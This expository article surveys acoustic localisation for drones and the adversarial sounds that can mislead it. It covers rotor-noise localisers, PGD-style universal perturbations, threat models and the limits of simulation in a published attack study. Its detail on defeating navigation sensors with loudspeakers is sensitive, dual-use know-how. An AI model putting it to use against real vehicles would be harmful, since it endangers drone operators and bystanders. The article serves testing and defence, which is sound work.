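# Adversarial sound against acoustic localisation in drones and other autonomous vehicles: testing, defence and safety

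## How a vehicle finds its position from sound, and how added sound can mislead it

Acoustic localisation estimates a position from sound received by one or more microphones. Engineers have tried it on drones (small uncrewed aircraft, most with four or more rotors), on wheeled robots, and in ground stations that track drones. The sound may come from the vehicle's own rotors, from a loudspeaker, or from an echo. A microphone adds together every sound that reaches it, so anyone with a loudspeaker in range can add sound to the measurement without touching the vehicle, its software or its radio link, and this can make the computed position wrong.

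### Why anyone would navigate by sound

Satellite positioning locates a drone to within metres outdoors but is extremely hard to use indoors, as Sun, Wang and colleagues point out in *AIM* (2022). Cameras need light and a clear view. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, works poorly in fog and around glass.

Sound has none of these particular problems. In *Saranga*, Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026) flew a 460-gram drone through obstacle courses using the echoes of its own ultrasound (sound too high for people to hear). It avoided collisions in 18 of 20 runs in fog that cut camera visibility below 0.75 m, in all 20 runs in near darkness, and in 15 of 20 under artificial snow. The sensing used 1.2 milliwatts. The drone used sound to avoid obstacles rather than to find its position on a map, but sound is attractive for both tasks for the same reasons.

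Security is another argument for using sound, but it deserves some suspicion, because an attacker who has trouble finding a silent microphone can still play sound at it. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, calls sound the channel that a radio jammer cannot reach. *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on detecting drones from the ground, goes further and describes acoustic sensors as difficult to detect or jam because they do not transmit.

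### Three arrangements

In self-noise localisation, the drone carries microphones and its own rotors supply the sound. Rotor noise reflects off the surroundings, and the echoes depend on the drone's position. The method therefore needs no loudspeaker or power for one. *Acoustic Beamforming for Object-relative Distance Estimation and Control in Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2023) describes a mounted quadrotor that controlled its distance from an object using two microphones and its own propulsion noise. Wilshin, Amos and Bomphrey (2022), in *Seeing with sound*, used changes in a drone's self-noise near surfaces to steer it away from obstacles and a second drone.

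In the beacon-or-echo arrangement, the vehicle still carries the microphones, but it listens for a signal emitted for this purpose. The signal comes either from a beacon, which is a loudspeaker at a known place, or from the vehicle itself, which times the echo. *Blind as a bat* (2023) reports that a tiny drone with a buzzer located walls to about 8 cm in flight. Propeller noise is the main problem. An echo loses energy travelling out and back and at the reflecting surface, so it may be weaker than the noise of the nearby rotors when it reaches the microphone.

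The remaining arrangement puts the microphones outside the vehicle. Sun and colleagues tracked an unmodified drone indoors with one four-microphone array. A single array gives only a direction, so to find the position they also used the pitch of the propellers. A propeller with $n$ blades turning $f$ times a second makes a tone at $nf$, so the tones give the rotor speeds and hence the thrust, which a model of the drone's mechanics converts into acceleration and velocity. Their mean error in complex indoor spaces was 46% lower than that of a commercial ultra-wideband radio system. Wang, Mottola and colleagues (2022), in *MicNest*, instead put a loudspeaker on the drone and microphones at the landing site. They located the drone twenty times a second, with a relative error of 0.53% at 120 m, or about 64 cm. A drone that steers by a position calculated on the ground still needs a link to receive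 it.

Microphones locate sound much more accurately when they are kept away from the rotors. DroneXL reports on SonicFly, a Duke University drone that follows another drone by the sound of its rotors. The flying microphones had a mean bearing error of 31.2 degrees, against 6.86 degrees for twelve units on the ground. SonicFly is related to these three arrangements but is not one of them, because it finds another aircraft's position relative to itself rather than its own position in the world.

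### From delay to distance and direction

Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so it covers about 3.4 cm in 0.1 milliseconds. Most of what follows depends on this conversion between time and distance.

Suppose a beacon emits a click at a known time and the drone's clock is synchronised with the beacon's. Multiplying the click's travel time by the speed of sound, about 343 m/s, gives the drone's distance from the beacon. In two dimensions, this places the drone on a circle around the beacon. A second beacon narrows the position to two points, and a third, not in line with the first two, shows which is correct. If something delays the detected click by 0.1 ms, the estimated distance grows by 3.4 cm. If the drone is instead using an echo to measure its distance from a wall, the same delay adds only 1.7 cm, because the sound travels to the wall and back.

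Often nobody knows when the sound left. Two microphones can still compare notes, because the wavefront reaches one before the other. For a distant source, microphones a distance $d$ apart and an arrival-time difference $\Delta t$,

$$\sin\theta = \frac{343\,\Delta t}{d},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle away from straight ahead. SonicFly's neighbouring microphones are 7.5 cm apart. A difference of 0.1 ms there means $3.43/7.5 = 0.46$, an angle of 27 degrees. Spread the microphones 1.82 m apart and the same 0.1 ms means about one degree. So a tiny error in timing is harmless on a wide array and ruinous on a compact one, which is worth knowing before anyone quotes a timing error as small.

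A wider array makes phase ambiguous at lower frequencies. This matters because rotor noise is mostly steady tones, which have no beginning to time, so a computer can compare only their phase, the point each microphone has reached in the repeating wave. Phase becomes ambiguous once the microphones are more than half a wavelength apart, which at a spacing of 7.5 cm starts at around 2.3 kHz. This is consistent with DroneXL's report that SonicFly worked best between 1 and 2 kHz and got worse when its network received everything up to 6 kHz.

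### What a room does to a sound

Indoors, a microphone receives the direct sound and then many reflections. The room impulse response is what a microphone at one point records, echoes included, when a single click sounds at another. It depends on the room and on the positions of the source and microphone.

Any sound can be treated as a long row of clicks of different strengths, each one trailing its own set of echoes. Adding all those trails up is called convolution. In *A Survey of Sound Source Localization with Deep Learning Methods* (2021), Grumiaux, Girin and colleagues write the signal at microphone $i$ in this form:

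$$x_i(t) = \sum_{\tau} r_i(\tau)\, s(t-\tau) + n_i(t).$$

Here $s$ is the emitted sound, $r_i$ is the room impulse response between the source and microphone $i$, and $n_i$ is noise. If the response consists of a direct path of strength 1 and one echo of half strength arriving three samples later, the microphone receives $s(t) + 0.5\,s(t-3)$. Moving the source changes the delays and strengths, so the recording contains information about position. This is also why a self-noise localiser can rely on reflections, which are usually a nuisance.

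With two sources, the microphone receives the sum of two such convolutions. An attacker's sound $p$ adds the term $\sum_\tau q_i(\tau)\,p(t-\tau)$, where $q_i$ is the impulse response of the path from the attacker's loudspeaker to microphone $i$. The attacker chooses $p$, but $q_i$ depends on the room and the drone's position.

Classical methods use explicit formulas to calculate a sound's direction from the microphone signals, and they are hard to beat in easy conditions. In *Neural Array-Generic Direction-of-Arrival Estimation Exploiting Array Transfer Functions*, Heikkinen, Politis and colleagues (2026) compared their neural network with MUSIC, a classical method from the 1980s. For a single source in a simulated reverberant room, MUSIC's average error was 1.5 degrees and the network's was 4.0. With four sources in three dimensions, MUSIC's error was 53.4 degrees and the network's was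 30.7, even though MUSIC was given the number of sources. Four rotors and their echoes look much more like the second problem. However, Heikkinen and colleagues note that nearly all learned localisers work only with the microphone array they were trained on, so changing the array can mean retraining.

### A localiser that uses its own rotor noise

Serussi, Shor and colleagues (2024), in *Active propulsion noise shaping for multi-rotor aircraft localization*, built a complete system that locates a drone in a known room from the drone's own noise. Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2026), who had all worked on that system, later attacked it in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*.

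The work started with a real rotor. Serussi and colleagues recorded one spinning on a tripod in a semi-anechoic room (one that absorbs most reflections), with four microphones at eight distances between 0.53 and 1.03 m. Moving blades are awkward to simulate, so they replaced the rotor with 256 stationary point sources on two rings. Source $s$ emits

$$a_s(t)=\sum_k \alpha_{sk}\cos(2k\omega t+\psi_{sk}),$$

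where $\omega$ is the rotation speed, the 2 stands for two blades, and $\alpha$ and $\psi$ set the strength and phase of each of four tones. That makes 2,048 adjustable numbers, which they fitted so that the simulated pressure around the rotor matched the recordings.

Next they simulated a drone with four such rotors, set in a square 1.42 m apart, in a two-dimensional room measuring 5 m by 5 m. The simulation produces echoes by placing a mirror image of each sound source behind every wall, and each image emits the source's sound at half strength. It includes only one bounce per wall. Eight microphones are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.91 m around the drone's centre. The drone is large for the room, and with the margin they left at the walls, its centre could move only within a square roughly 3.1 m wide.

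The rotors turn at 23.46 revolutions per second, so the tones lie between about 23 and 141 Hz, with wavelengths from about 15 m down to 2.4 m. The drone's position affects the phase of the echoes, and the method uses this rather than the timing of a click. If the drone moves 10 cm towards a wall, the echo's path shortens by 20 cm, which shifts the echo's phase by about 10 degrees in the 47 Hz tone and 30 degrees in the 141 Hz tone. Because the direct sound from rotor to microphone stays the same, the shifted echo changes the combined sound by a different amount at each microphone.

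A neural network turns those mixtures into a position. Its input is 0.34 seconds of sound, the time the rotors take to turn eight times. The system splits this sound into short slices, expresses them as the strength and phase of each frequency, and tags every piece with its time and microphone. A transformer encoder (a type of network that relates every part of its input to every other part) processes the result together with the drone's compass heading, and a final stage outputs two coordinates. Serussi and colleagues sampled 3,969 positions in the room at 64 headings each. They trained the network on 80% of these examples, adjusting it to reduce the squared distance between its output and the true position, and split the rest between validation and testing.

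The paper's more original idea is to let the drone alter its own sound. A rotor turning at a steady speed has angle $\omega t$ at time $t$. Rotor phase modulation adds a small offset $\phi(t)$, so that the rotor runs slightly ahead or behind in a repeating pattern. The offsets change how the four rotors' waves reinforce and cancel around the drone. In effect, the drone measures the same spot with a changing sound source, and each variation can help it tell apart positions that sounded alike when the rotors turned steadily.

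Serussi and colleagues trained the pattern of rotor offsets jointly with the network. They could do this because their simulation is differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how a slight change in any rotor's offset would alter the final position error, through the room model and the network together. Penalties discouraged extreme rotor speeds, extreme accelerations and any net change in thrust. The printed speed limit, 8,000 radians per second, is more than fifty times the normal speed of about 147, so it can hardly have constrained the pattern, and the other two penalties must have kept it flyable.

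The localiser's reported accuracy is a few centimetres. Learned offsets beat the best hand-made pattern by a factor of more than 2.7. Combining estimates made at the same spot under 64 different headings improved accuracy more than thirteenfold, and training the system with that combination in place brought another factor of 1.5. The reported accuracy therefore depends heavily on combining headings, since an error of 3 cm after combining would correspond to about 40 cm from a single heading. A drone that hovered and turned through all 64 headings would spend almost 22 seconds recording, plus the time to turn.

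All these localisation results come from a two-dimensional simulation fitted to recordings of one rotor in free space. The localiser was given its heading and trained on the map of the room, and the rotors followed their commanded offsets perfectly except in one noise test. Under these conditions, it was fairly robust to deviations of more than 20% in the room's size, shape and reflectivity. It also tolerated realistic levels of random microphone noise, but that is a poor test of how it would handle sound designed to mislead it.

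### Sound designed to cause an error

An adversarial perturbation is a signal added to a model's input and optimised to make its output wrong. The attacker looks for the perturbation $p$ that maximises the error $L(p)=\|F(x+p)-y\|^2$, where $F$ is the localiser, $x$ is its clean input and $y$ is the true position. The perturbation must stay within set limits, for instance on its loudness, because otherwise the attacker could ruin any recording just by adding enough noise.

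How an attacker searches for a misleading sound depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know everything about it, including its internal weights. In a black-box attack, they do not know the internals, so they might try sounds and watch the outputs, or design the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. White-box results usually show how badly a model can fail against a well-informed attacker, but not how likely an attack is.

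Shor and colleagues look for a universal perturbation, a single sound meant to work at all positions of the drone. They argue that computing a new perturbation for every input suits images better than rooms, because a sound played from one loudspeaker arrives differently at every point and the attacker does not control what the microphones finally receive. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any large error by increasing the distance between the estimated and true positions, whereas in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to decrease the distance between the estimate and a chosen false position.

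Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to run a white-box search. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the error would grow if each number in $p$ increased slightly. In its common form PGD moves every number by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the error, and then pulls any number that has crossed the limit back to it:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(p))\big).$$

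$\Pi$ is the pulling back, the "projection". (An attacker who wants a larger error is climbing, not descending; the name has stuck regardless.)

A toy localiser can illustrate the attack. It reads two sound samples and outputs one coordinate in metres, $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. The clean input is $(0.5,\ 0.25)$, so $F = 1.0$, which is correct. The attacker adds a change $p$ to the samples, limited to 0.1 for each sample, and uses a step of 0.08. At $p=(0,0)$ the squared error and its gradient are both zero, so the search starts slightly away, at $p=(0.01,\ 0)$, to get a direction. There the output is 1.03 m and the gradient is $(0.18,\ -0.12)$. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first sample and lowers the second. One step gives $p=(0.09,\ -0.08)$ and an output of 1.43 m. The next step would give $(0.17,\ -0.16)$, which the projection cuts back to $(0.1,\ -0.1)$. The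 output is now 1.5 m, which is wrong by half a metre, and further steps don't change it. A targeted attack under the same limits could produce any false position from 0.5 to 1.5 m, but none outside that range.

This does more damage than random noise of equal size because the effects of random changes partly cancel. In the toy case, changes of 0.1 with random signs cause the full half-metre error half of the time and only 0.1 m otherwise. Cancellation gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. For a linear model with $N$ equally important inputs, a perturbation with every sign chosen well does about $\sqrt{N}$ times the damage of a random one. The localiser of Serussi and colleagues takes 8 microphones times 1,025 time steps, or 8,200 numbers, for which the ratio would be about 90. A real attacker would get less than that, because the network is not linear and one loudspeaker in a room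 cannot set 8,200 numbers independently. Still, the comparison explains why a localiser can pass a white-noise test and fail against a quieter, designed sound. Rotor phase modulation therefore has a second possible use as a defence, because the drone can vary its own sound and an outside loudspeaker does not follow the changes.

### How much of this is in use by 2026

Microphones on the ground are the most developed of the three arrangements. DroneXL describes ground-based acoustic detection as an established commercial category, with sensor networks across Ukrainian towns that listen for incoming attack drones. Those networks track other people's aircraft, and there is less evidence that drones use sound for their own guidance in practice. Sun and colleagues ran their indoor tracker in a warehouse, and Wang, He and colleagues (2023) wrote up the MicNest landing system with three co-authors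 from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. This work shows industrial interest but not routine use.

Velmurugan and colleagues note that ground robots commonly use ultrasonic echoes to avoid obstacles. On small drones, echo sensing is still mostly limited to experimental flights, including their own.

Commercial aircraft have also carried microphones. The delivery company Zipline developed an array of eight, mounted on probes ahead of the wing, to detect and avoid other aircraft, according to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*. In sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023), the company credited its onboard detect-and-avoid system with helping it expand beyond the hundreds of drones it then had in seven countries. A false sound would corrupt this system's collision warnings, not the drone's estimate of its own position. Methods for following another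 drone by sound have developed more slowly. *On-Board Relative Bearing Estimation for Teams of Drones Using Sound* (2016) demonstrated this with two drones, but the method needed a deliberate acoustic signal once the follower's own engines were running. Ten years later, SonicFly does not need that signal, but its designers gave the leader two-bladed propellers and the follower three-bladed ones so that their sounds could be told apart. Its results come from a preprint by the team that built it.

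Self-noise localisation is the furthest from use. Its hardware demonstrations concern nearby surfaces, and its centimetre-level positions come from a simulated flat room.

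## Deciding what the attacker can know, reach and play

A threat model lists what the attacker can know and do, and a test result means little without one. An attacker with the localiser's weights and a loudspeaker beside every microphone can probably cause a large error in any vehicle, while a stranger with a phone speaker in the next street probably can't cause any.

Withstanding a strong attacker is good evidence that a localiser is robust, while failing against one reveals a weakness that may still be hard to exploit. If a weak attacker succeeds, that is alarming, but a weak attacker's failure proves little. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, classifies audio attacks as white-box or black-box and as digital or physical, but these two distinctions are not enough for assessing a real vehicle.

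| Choice | Strong assumption, and what it implies | Weak assumption, and what it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | The attacker has the weights. The error is near the worst case, but few real attackers could cause it. | The attacker has only a substitute model. Success points to a practical danger; failure may mean the substitute was poor. |
| Knowledge of the room | The attacker has exact impulse responses. The attack may stop working when someone moves a cupboard. | The attacker knows only the kind of room. A sound that works should also work in similar rooms. |
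| Loudspeakers | Several, placed anywhere. The attacker can shape the sound at each microphone almost separately. | One, in a fixed place. Success needs little equipment; failure leaves larger set-ups untested. |
| Loudness | No limit. Success means little, because enough noise ruins any recording. | Only what real equipment delivers from a realistic distance. Success is a danger at that distance; failure does not cover louder or closer sources. |
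| Bandwidth | Every frequency the microphones record. The attack may need tones that common loudspeakers cannot play. | The range of a common loudspeaker. Failure does not rule out a better one. |
| Tracking | The attacker knows the vehicle's position and heading at every moment. Success may depend on that tracking. | The attacker plays one sound throughout. Success needs no tracking equipment. |
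| Adaptation | The attacker knows the defence and designs against it. A defence that survives deserves some trust. | The attacker ignores the defence. Its success may last only until somebody studies it. |

### The attacker controls the source, not the input

Someone attacking an image classifier on a computer can change each pixel separately, while an acoustic attacker sets only what the loudspeakers play. With several loudspeakers, the microphones receive, at each frequency $f$,

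$$\mathbf{x}'(f)=\mathbf{x}(f)+\mathbf{Q}(f)\,\mathbf{p}(f).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the clean signals at the microphones, $\mathbf{p}$ lists what the loudspeakers play, and $\mathbf{Q}$ holds the change in strength and phase along every path from a loudspeaker to a microphone, including echoes. With one loudspeaker and eight microphones, the attacker chooses one strength and one phase per frequency, and $\mathbf{Q}$ determines how that sound arrives at each microphone. With eight well-placed loudspeakers, an attacker who knew $\mathbf{Q}$ exactly could in principle set all eight signals independently. The extra loudspeakers are much less useful to an attacker who does not know $\mathbf{Q}$, so an assessor should consider equipment and knowledge of the room together.

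The self-noise system of Serussi and colleagues has a ring of microphones 1.82 m across. If a loudspeaker is 10 m from the ring's centre, in line with two opposite microphones, its sound reaches the far microphone 5.3 ms after the near one and about 1.6 dB weaker, even without echoes. If the drone then moves 17 cm directly away, a 1 kHz tone arrives half a cycle later and is inverted at the microphone. At 100 Hz the same inversion takes 1.7 m of movement, so low frequencies are easier to keep aligned with a moving drone.

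They are harder to play, though. For *DroneAudioset*, Gupta, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) recorded two drones together with a portable Bluetooth loudspeaker whose range starts at 63 Hz. Such a loudspeaker would not reproduce the lowest tones that the self-noise localiser uses. The range of the drone's microphones matters too, and in Gupta and colleagues' arrays it starts at 60 Hz.

### A loudspeaker against the rotors

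In open air, sound from a small source spreads over a sphere. Doubling the distance quadruples the sphere's area and quarters the intensity, which is a drop of $10\log_{10}4$, or about 6 dB. If the level at 1 m is $L(1)$, the level at $r$ metres is

$$L(r)=L(1)-20\log_{10} r.$$

Gupta and colleagues measured 76.9 dBA at low throttle and 91.8 dBA at high throttle, 1 m from the larger of their drones, which has 45 cm between diagonally opposite motors. For microphones mounted at half that distance, 50 cm from the drone, the spreading rule adds 6 dB, giving about 83 and 98 dB. Suppose the attacker's loudspeaker produces 90 dB at 1 m, roughly the level of a scream.

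| Distance of loudspeaker | Its level at the microphones | Compared with rotors, low throttle | Compared with rotors, high throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 90 dB | 7 dB louder | 8 dB quieter |
| 10 m | 70 dB | 13 dB quieter | 28 dB quieter |
| 40 m | 58 dB | 25 dB quieter | 40 dB quieter |

From 40 m away, the loudspeaker would have to produce about 130 dB at 1 m to match the rotor noise at high throttle, far more than a portable speaker can.

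These figures are rough and probably favour the attacker. Gupta and colleagues measured the ratio directly, with microphones 25 and 50 cm from the drones and the loudspeaker 1 to 9 m away. The loudspeaker's sound was always weaker than the drones', by 2.5 to 57.2 dB. The largest differences include playback at speech level, around 60 dB. Microphones on the frame also pick up wind from the propellers and vibration through the structure. In addition, dBA measurements discount low frequencies, much as human hearing does, so they understate the strength of a 50 Hz rotor tone.

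Indoors, reflections add to the direct sound, so the level falls more slowly with distance. The rule of 6 dB per doubling of distance predicts a drop of 12 dB between 2.5 and 10 m. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) gives drops of 7.8, 5 and 10 dB for three drones hovering indoors. Sound from an attacker's loudspeaker would also carry farther indoors than the rule predicts.

A sound quieter than a drone's rotors can still do harm. Huang, Tsay and colleagues (2020), in *A Noise Tolerant Spread Spectrum Sound-Based Local Positioning System*, fixed a quadcopter to a stand in a greenhouse, with a microphone 30 cm from its centre and four loudspeakers at the corners of a 12 by 6 m area. When the loudspeakers played one at a time, running the rotors raised the position error only from 15.9 to 23.2 mm. The receiver compared the recording with the known code in each signal, which strengthens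 the code relative to unrelated noise. The gain can be around 33 dB for a code of 2,047 elements. The signals were also above 10 kHz, while the rotor noise was concentrated at lower frequencies. An attacker's sound should therefore be compared with the noise in its own frequency band, because comparing it with the total noise level can make it look weaker than it is.

A self-noise localiser depends on echoes, so it may be better to compare the loudspeaker with the echo than with the direct rotor noise. Suppose a wall is 2 m away and reflects sound at half strength, as in the simulation by Serussi and colleagues. The echo travels about 4 m, against 0.5 m for the direct sound, so it loses 18 dB more to spreading and another 6 dB at the wall, which puts it 24 dB below the direct rotor noise. The loudspeaker at 10 m is only 4 dB weaker than this echo at high throttle and 11 dB stronger at low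 throttle.

### What the attacker knows about the model and the room

Most evidence on attackers with limited knowledge comes from speech systems, and it suggests that how much the attacker knows matters a great deal. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made four speech-denoising models output gibberish, but reported negative results for targeted attacks and for transferring attacks between models. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks systems that combine sound with other inputs, also found limited transfer. A white-box result for one localiser is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with limited knowledge could do to another.

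Exact knowledge of the room seems to matter less for attacks on speech recognition. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (March 2026) describes an attack optimised on more than 700 simulated rooms at once, because nobody can predict the layout of the real one. The simulation also included the frequency response of a typical loudspeaker and microphone. *Imperio* (2019) compared generic attacks with ones tailored to a room. It tried the generic attacks in three rooms of about 31 to 77 m², and they did best in the lecture room, which had the longest reverberation.

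*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that attacks built on impulse responses from a single room did almost as well as those built on 32 or 128 rooms, which suggests that the relative position of loudspeaker and listener may matter more than the room. A drone changes that position constantly, unlike a phone on a table, so a test with the drone in one spot leaves out what may be the attacker's main difficulty. This is one reason to give weight to the universal attack of Shor and colleagues.

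### Following the vehicle and reacting to it

An attacker who wants to hide a sound among the rotor tones has to match their pitch. *An embedded multichannel sound acquisition system for drone audition* (2021) reports that a drone's noise level differed by only 0.3 dB between hovering and moving, but its pitch was stable in a hover and varied in motion. The four motors, which may turn at slightly different speeds, also produced several pitches at once. A fixed set of tones that matches the drone in a hover may therefore stop matching when it moves.

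Movement also shifts the frequency of the attacker's tones. A drone flying at 5 m/s towards a loudspeaker receives tones about 1.5% higher than the loudspeaker plays. The rotors' tones do not shift, because the rotors travel with the microphones. For the self-noise localiser's highest tone, at 141 Hz, the shift is 2 Hz, which adds up to 0.7 of a cycle over the localiser's 0.34-second input. A test on stationary positions cannot show whether an attack still works with this shift.

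Delay also limits an attacker who listens to the rotors and plays sound in response, because sound has to travel to the attacker and back. Each way takes 29 ms over 10 m and 117 ms over 40 m. At the rotor speed in Serussi and colleagues' simulation, the response arrives at least 1.4 turns late from 10 m and 5.5 turns late from 40 m. Watching the rotors with a camera would remove the half of the delay that comes from sound travelling to the attacker. Predicting the rotor sound could remove more. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) explores something similar for speech, with a set delay between the speech the attack starts from and the segment it disturbs. Delay therefore protects a vehicle only if its sound is hard to predict, which matters for any defence based on varying the rotors.

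Researchers can test adaptation without building a fast attacker by optimising the attack with full knowledge of the defence. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI systems that hold spoken conversations, tested every comparison defence this way. Its simulated tests also covered 120 rooms and background chatter. Work on acoustic localisation should meet the same standard.

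### Hidden from whom?

Studies of speech attacks usually try to hide the sound from people. Some rely on masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one at a nearby pitch inaudible, and calculate how much sound can be added before people hear it. Others test whether listeners notice the sound. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the denoising study, used an ABX test, in which listeners hear two recordings and say which one a third matches. Listeners generally could not detect the added noise, though this varied between people and samples. *GhostPrefix* (2026), an attack that plays a short sound before a spoken command, uses both a signal-to-noise ratio and listeners' ratings of how natural and how unusual the sounds are. The listeners found its sounds less natural than real background recordings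 but did not rate them as clearly artificial.

A drone's own monitor is not bound by the limits of human hearing. It could look for tones that do not fit the rotor speeds, unexpected power, or sound that shifts in pitch as the drone moves. Shor and colleagues designed their limits mainly for this kind of monitor. They note that acoustic attacks have no widely accepted constraints, because what a vehicle can detect depends on its sensors and its normal sound. The useful measure would be the share of attacks that a specified monitor catches at a given false-alarm rate. Low volume and a matching rhythm are only indirect substitutes for it.

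A sound can also be hidden in one place but obvious in another. In the earlier example, with the drone at high throttle, a person standing 1 m from the loudspeaker and 10 m from the drone would hear the loudspeaker at 90 dB and the rotors at about 72 dB. The attack is therefore 18 dB above the rotor noise for that person, but 28 dB below it at the drone's microphones. A paper that gives only one signal-to-noise ratio should say where it applies.

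Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, deal with this problem in attacks on speech recognisers. They propose a Dual-Form Signal to Noise Ratio, which separates how well the sound is hidden at its source from how well it works on the victim. They argue that earlier researchers left out the effects of geometry and the acoustics that determine detection because they could not run physical tests on a large scale. Their study combines real-world tests with a fast simulator and covers more than 8 million adversarial trials.

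Taking acoustics into account raised the word error rate, the number of transcription mistakes divided by the number of words spoken, for the recognisers Whisper and wav2vec. The relative increase was up to 94.5%, which would take an error rate of 20% to about 39%, though a typical increase may be much smaller. A test that ignores acoustics can therefore underestimate an attacker, even though one might expect real air only to weaken attacks.

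### From speech recognisers to localisers

The spreading of sound, echoes and the limits of loudspeakers are the same whatever the microphone is connected to, so Cullen and colleagues' case for simulating them, and for measuring stealth and effect separately, also applies to drones. Their effect sizes do not carry over to drones, because they are measured as word error rates, which cannot be converted into localisation errors in metres.

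It is also uncertain how far to trust a simulator. In *AS2T* (2022), an attack on speaker recognition succeeded 85.3% of the time with simulated reverberation and 80.0% with real reverberation. The 2023 *Integrated Algorithm* study found substantially worse performance over the air. Physical attacks can still be strong. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played 100 altered utterances through a loudspeaker to smartphones and measured a word error rate of 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean playback. But that test was indoors at a fixed volume, and it left other rooms, distances and background noise to later work. Other studies also tested at short distances or in quiet rooms. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) varied the loudspeaker's angle at half a metre, though it also tried distances beyond 2 m, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) compared loudspeakers costing about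 $50 to $300 in a soundproof studio.

A flying drone is much noisier. In *AS2T*, white noise cut the attack's success from 69.7% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB to 1.3% at 0 dB. With a babble of voices, success was still 73.4% at 0 dB. Every loudspeaker recording by Gupta and colleagues was below 0 dB. These results do not show that rotor noise protects a self-noise localiser, because the attacker only has to disturb the echoes.

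The self-noise localiser also compares phases across eight microphones, whereas a speech recogniser can work from one, so a sound that confuses a recogniser everywhere may have no consistent effect on the localiser. But a recogniser has to cope with many rooms, while engineers train the localiser for one known room, so an attacker who can measure that room doesn't need 700 simulated ones.

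## Testing a localiser that listens to its own rotors

Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) were the first to attack a self-noise localiser, in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization*. A journal published the reviewed version in February 2026. Their attacker has the localiser's weights and an exact model of the room's acoustics, but only one fixed loudspeaker, which repeats the same sound wherever the drone is. They tested the attack entirely in simulation.

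The target is the localiser of Serussi and colleagues, which Shor and colleagues retrained for three indoor scenes: an apartment, an office and a smaller room. They placed the simulated drone at points 5 cm apart, with 32 headings at each point, which gave 125,000 recordings for the apartment, 65,000 for the office and 42,000 for the room. At that spacing, the apartment's recordings cover only about 10 m² of floor, probably because a drone nearly two metres across can't get close to walls or furniture.

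### A room stored in a neural network

Serussi and colleagues simulated echoes with mirror images of each sound source. This method becomes very slow in large or complicated rooms, and an attack search has to compute what the microphones receive repeatedly. Shor and colleagues therefore switched to neural acoustic fields, which Luo, Du and colleagues introduced in *Learning Neural Acoustic Fields* (2022).

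A neural acoustic field is a neural network that stores the acoustics of one room. Given the positions of a source and a listener, it outputs the room impulse response between them, even for a pair of positions not in its training data. Each room needs its own network.

Impulse responses are hard for a network to learn because one response can contain more than 10,000 values that vary sharply from one to the next. When Luo and colleagues trained a network to output those values directly, its error in the reverberation time (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB) was about 50%. They then divided the response into short slices and had the network predict the strength and phase of one frequency in one slice at a time. This reduced the error to 4.2% in the same room.

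The network also needs information about what is near the source and the listener. Luo and colleagues gave it a grid of values learned in training, spaced 25 cm apart across the floor plan. The same grid is used for the source and the listener, since swapping the two leaves the impulse response unchanged if both treat all directions alike. For pairs of positions kept out of training, the average error in reverberation time was 3.65% over six simulated scenes and 4.19% in one recorded real room.

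Shor and colleagues represent each rotor by 16 point sources, where Serussi and colleagues used 256. With four rotors and eight microphones, one simulated recording needs 512 impulse responses. The program convolves each response with the sound of its source, adds up the results at each microphone, and passes the attacker's sound through the same acoustic field. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can use gradients of the position error to adjust the loudspeaker's tones.

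### How real the rooms are

Shor and colleagues describe this as an extension from simulation to real acoustic data, which overstates it. Luo and colleagues trained the fields for their six scenes on SoundSpaces, a synthetic dataset. A ray-tracing program calculated its impulse responses from digital models of indoor spaces, with every source and listener at one fixed height. *SOAF* (2024), a later paper on learning acoustic fields, also calls SoundSpaces synthetic. Luo and colleagues did test their method on recordings from one real room, but it is not one of the three rooms in the attack study.

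Ray tracing treats sound as travelling in straight lines, which works when the wavelength is small compared with the room. Acousticians often put the lower frequency limit at about $2000\sqrt{T/V}$ Hz, where $T$ is the reverberation time in seconds and $V$ is the volume in cubic metres. For a room of 50 m³ with a reverberation time of 0.6 s, the limit is about 220 Hz. The highest rotor tone in the original localiser is 141 Hz, so ray tracing is least reliable for the tones that the localiser depends on.

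*SoundSpaces 2.0* (2022), which presents a newer version of the simulator, compares both versions with measurements at seven positions in a real apartment. The original had a much larger error than the newer version in the balance between direct and reflected sound. The comparison covers only 250 to 4,000 Hz, so it doesn't show how accurate either version is at the frequencies of the rotor tones.

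The simulated listener is also modelled on a human head, with stereo sound filtered to imitate the effect of a person's head and ears, and it can face only four directions. Shor and colleagues don't explain how they got from this to eight drone microphones at 32 headings. A head barely disturbs sound at 141 Hz, but it casts a noticeable acoustic shadow at 2 kHz, the top of the attacker's range.

The attack still works in the simulation despite these problems, because the localiser learned each room from the same acoustic field that the attacker uses. Any error in the field affects both equally and never shows up in the results. The study therefore tests an attacker who has perfect knowledge of a somewhat fictional room. It does not test whether the sound, or the localiser itself, would work in the real apartment.

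Three rooms are also a narrow sample. *Scene-wide Acoustic Parameter Estimation* (2024) reports that most scenes in this collection have a reverberation time of around 0.6 seconds, with little variation within or between them. A stairwell, a warehouse or a carpeted bedroom could behave quite differently.

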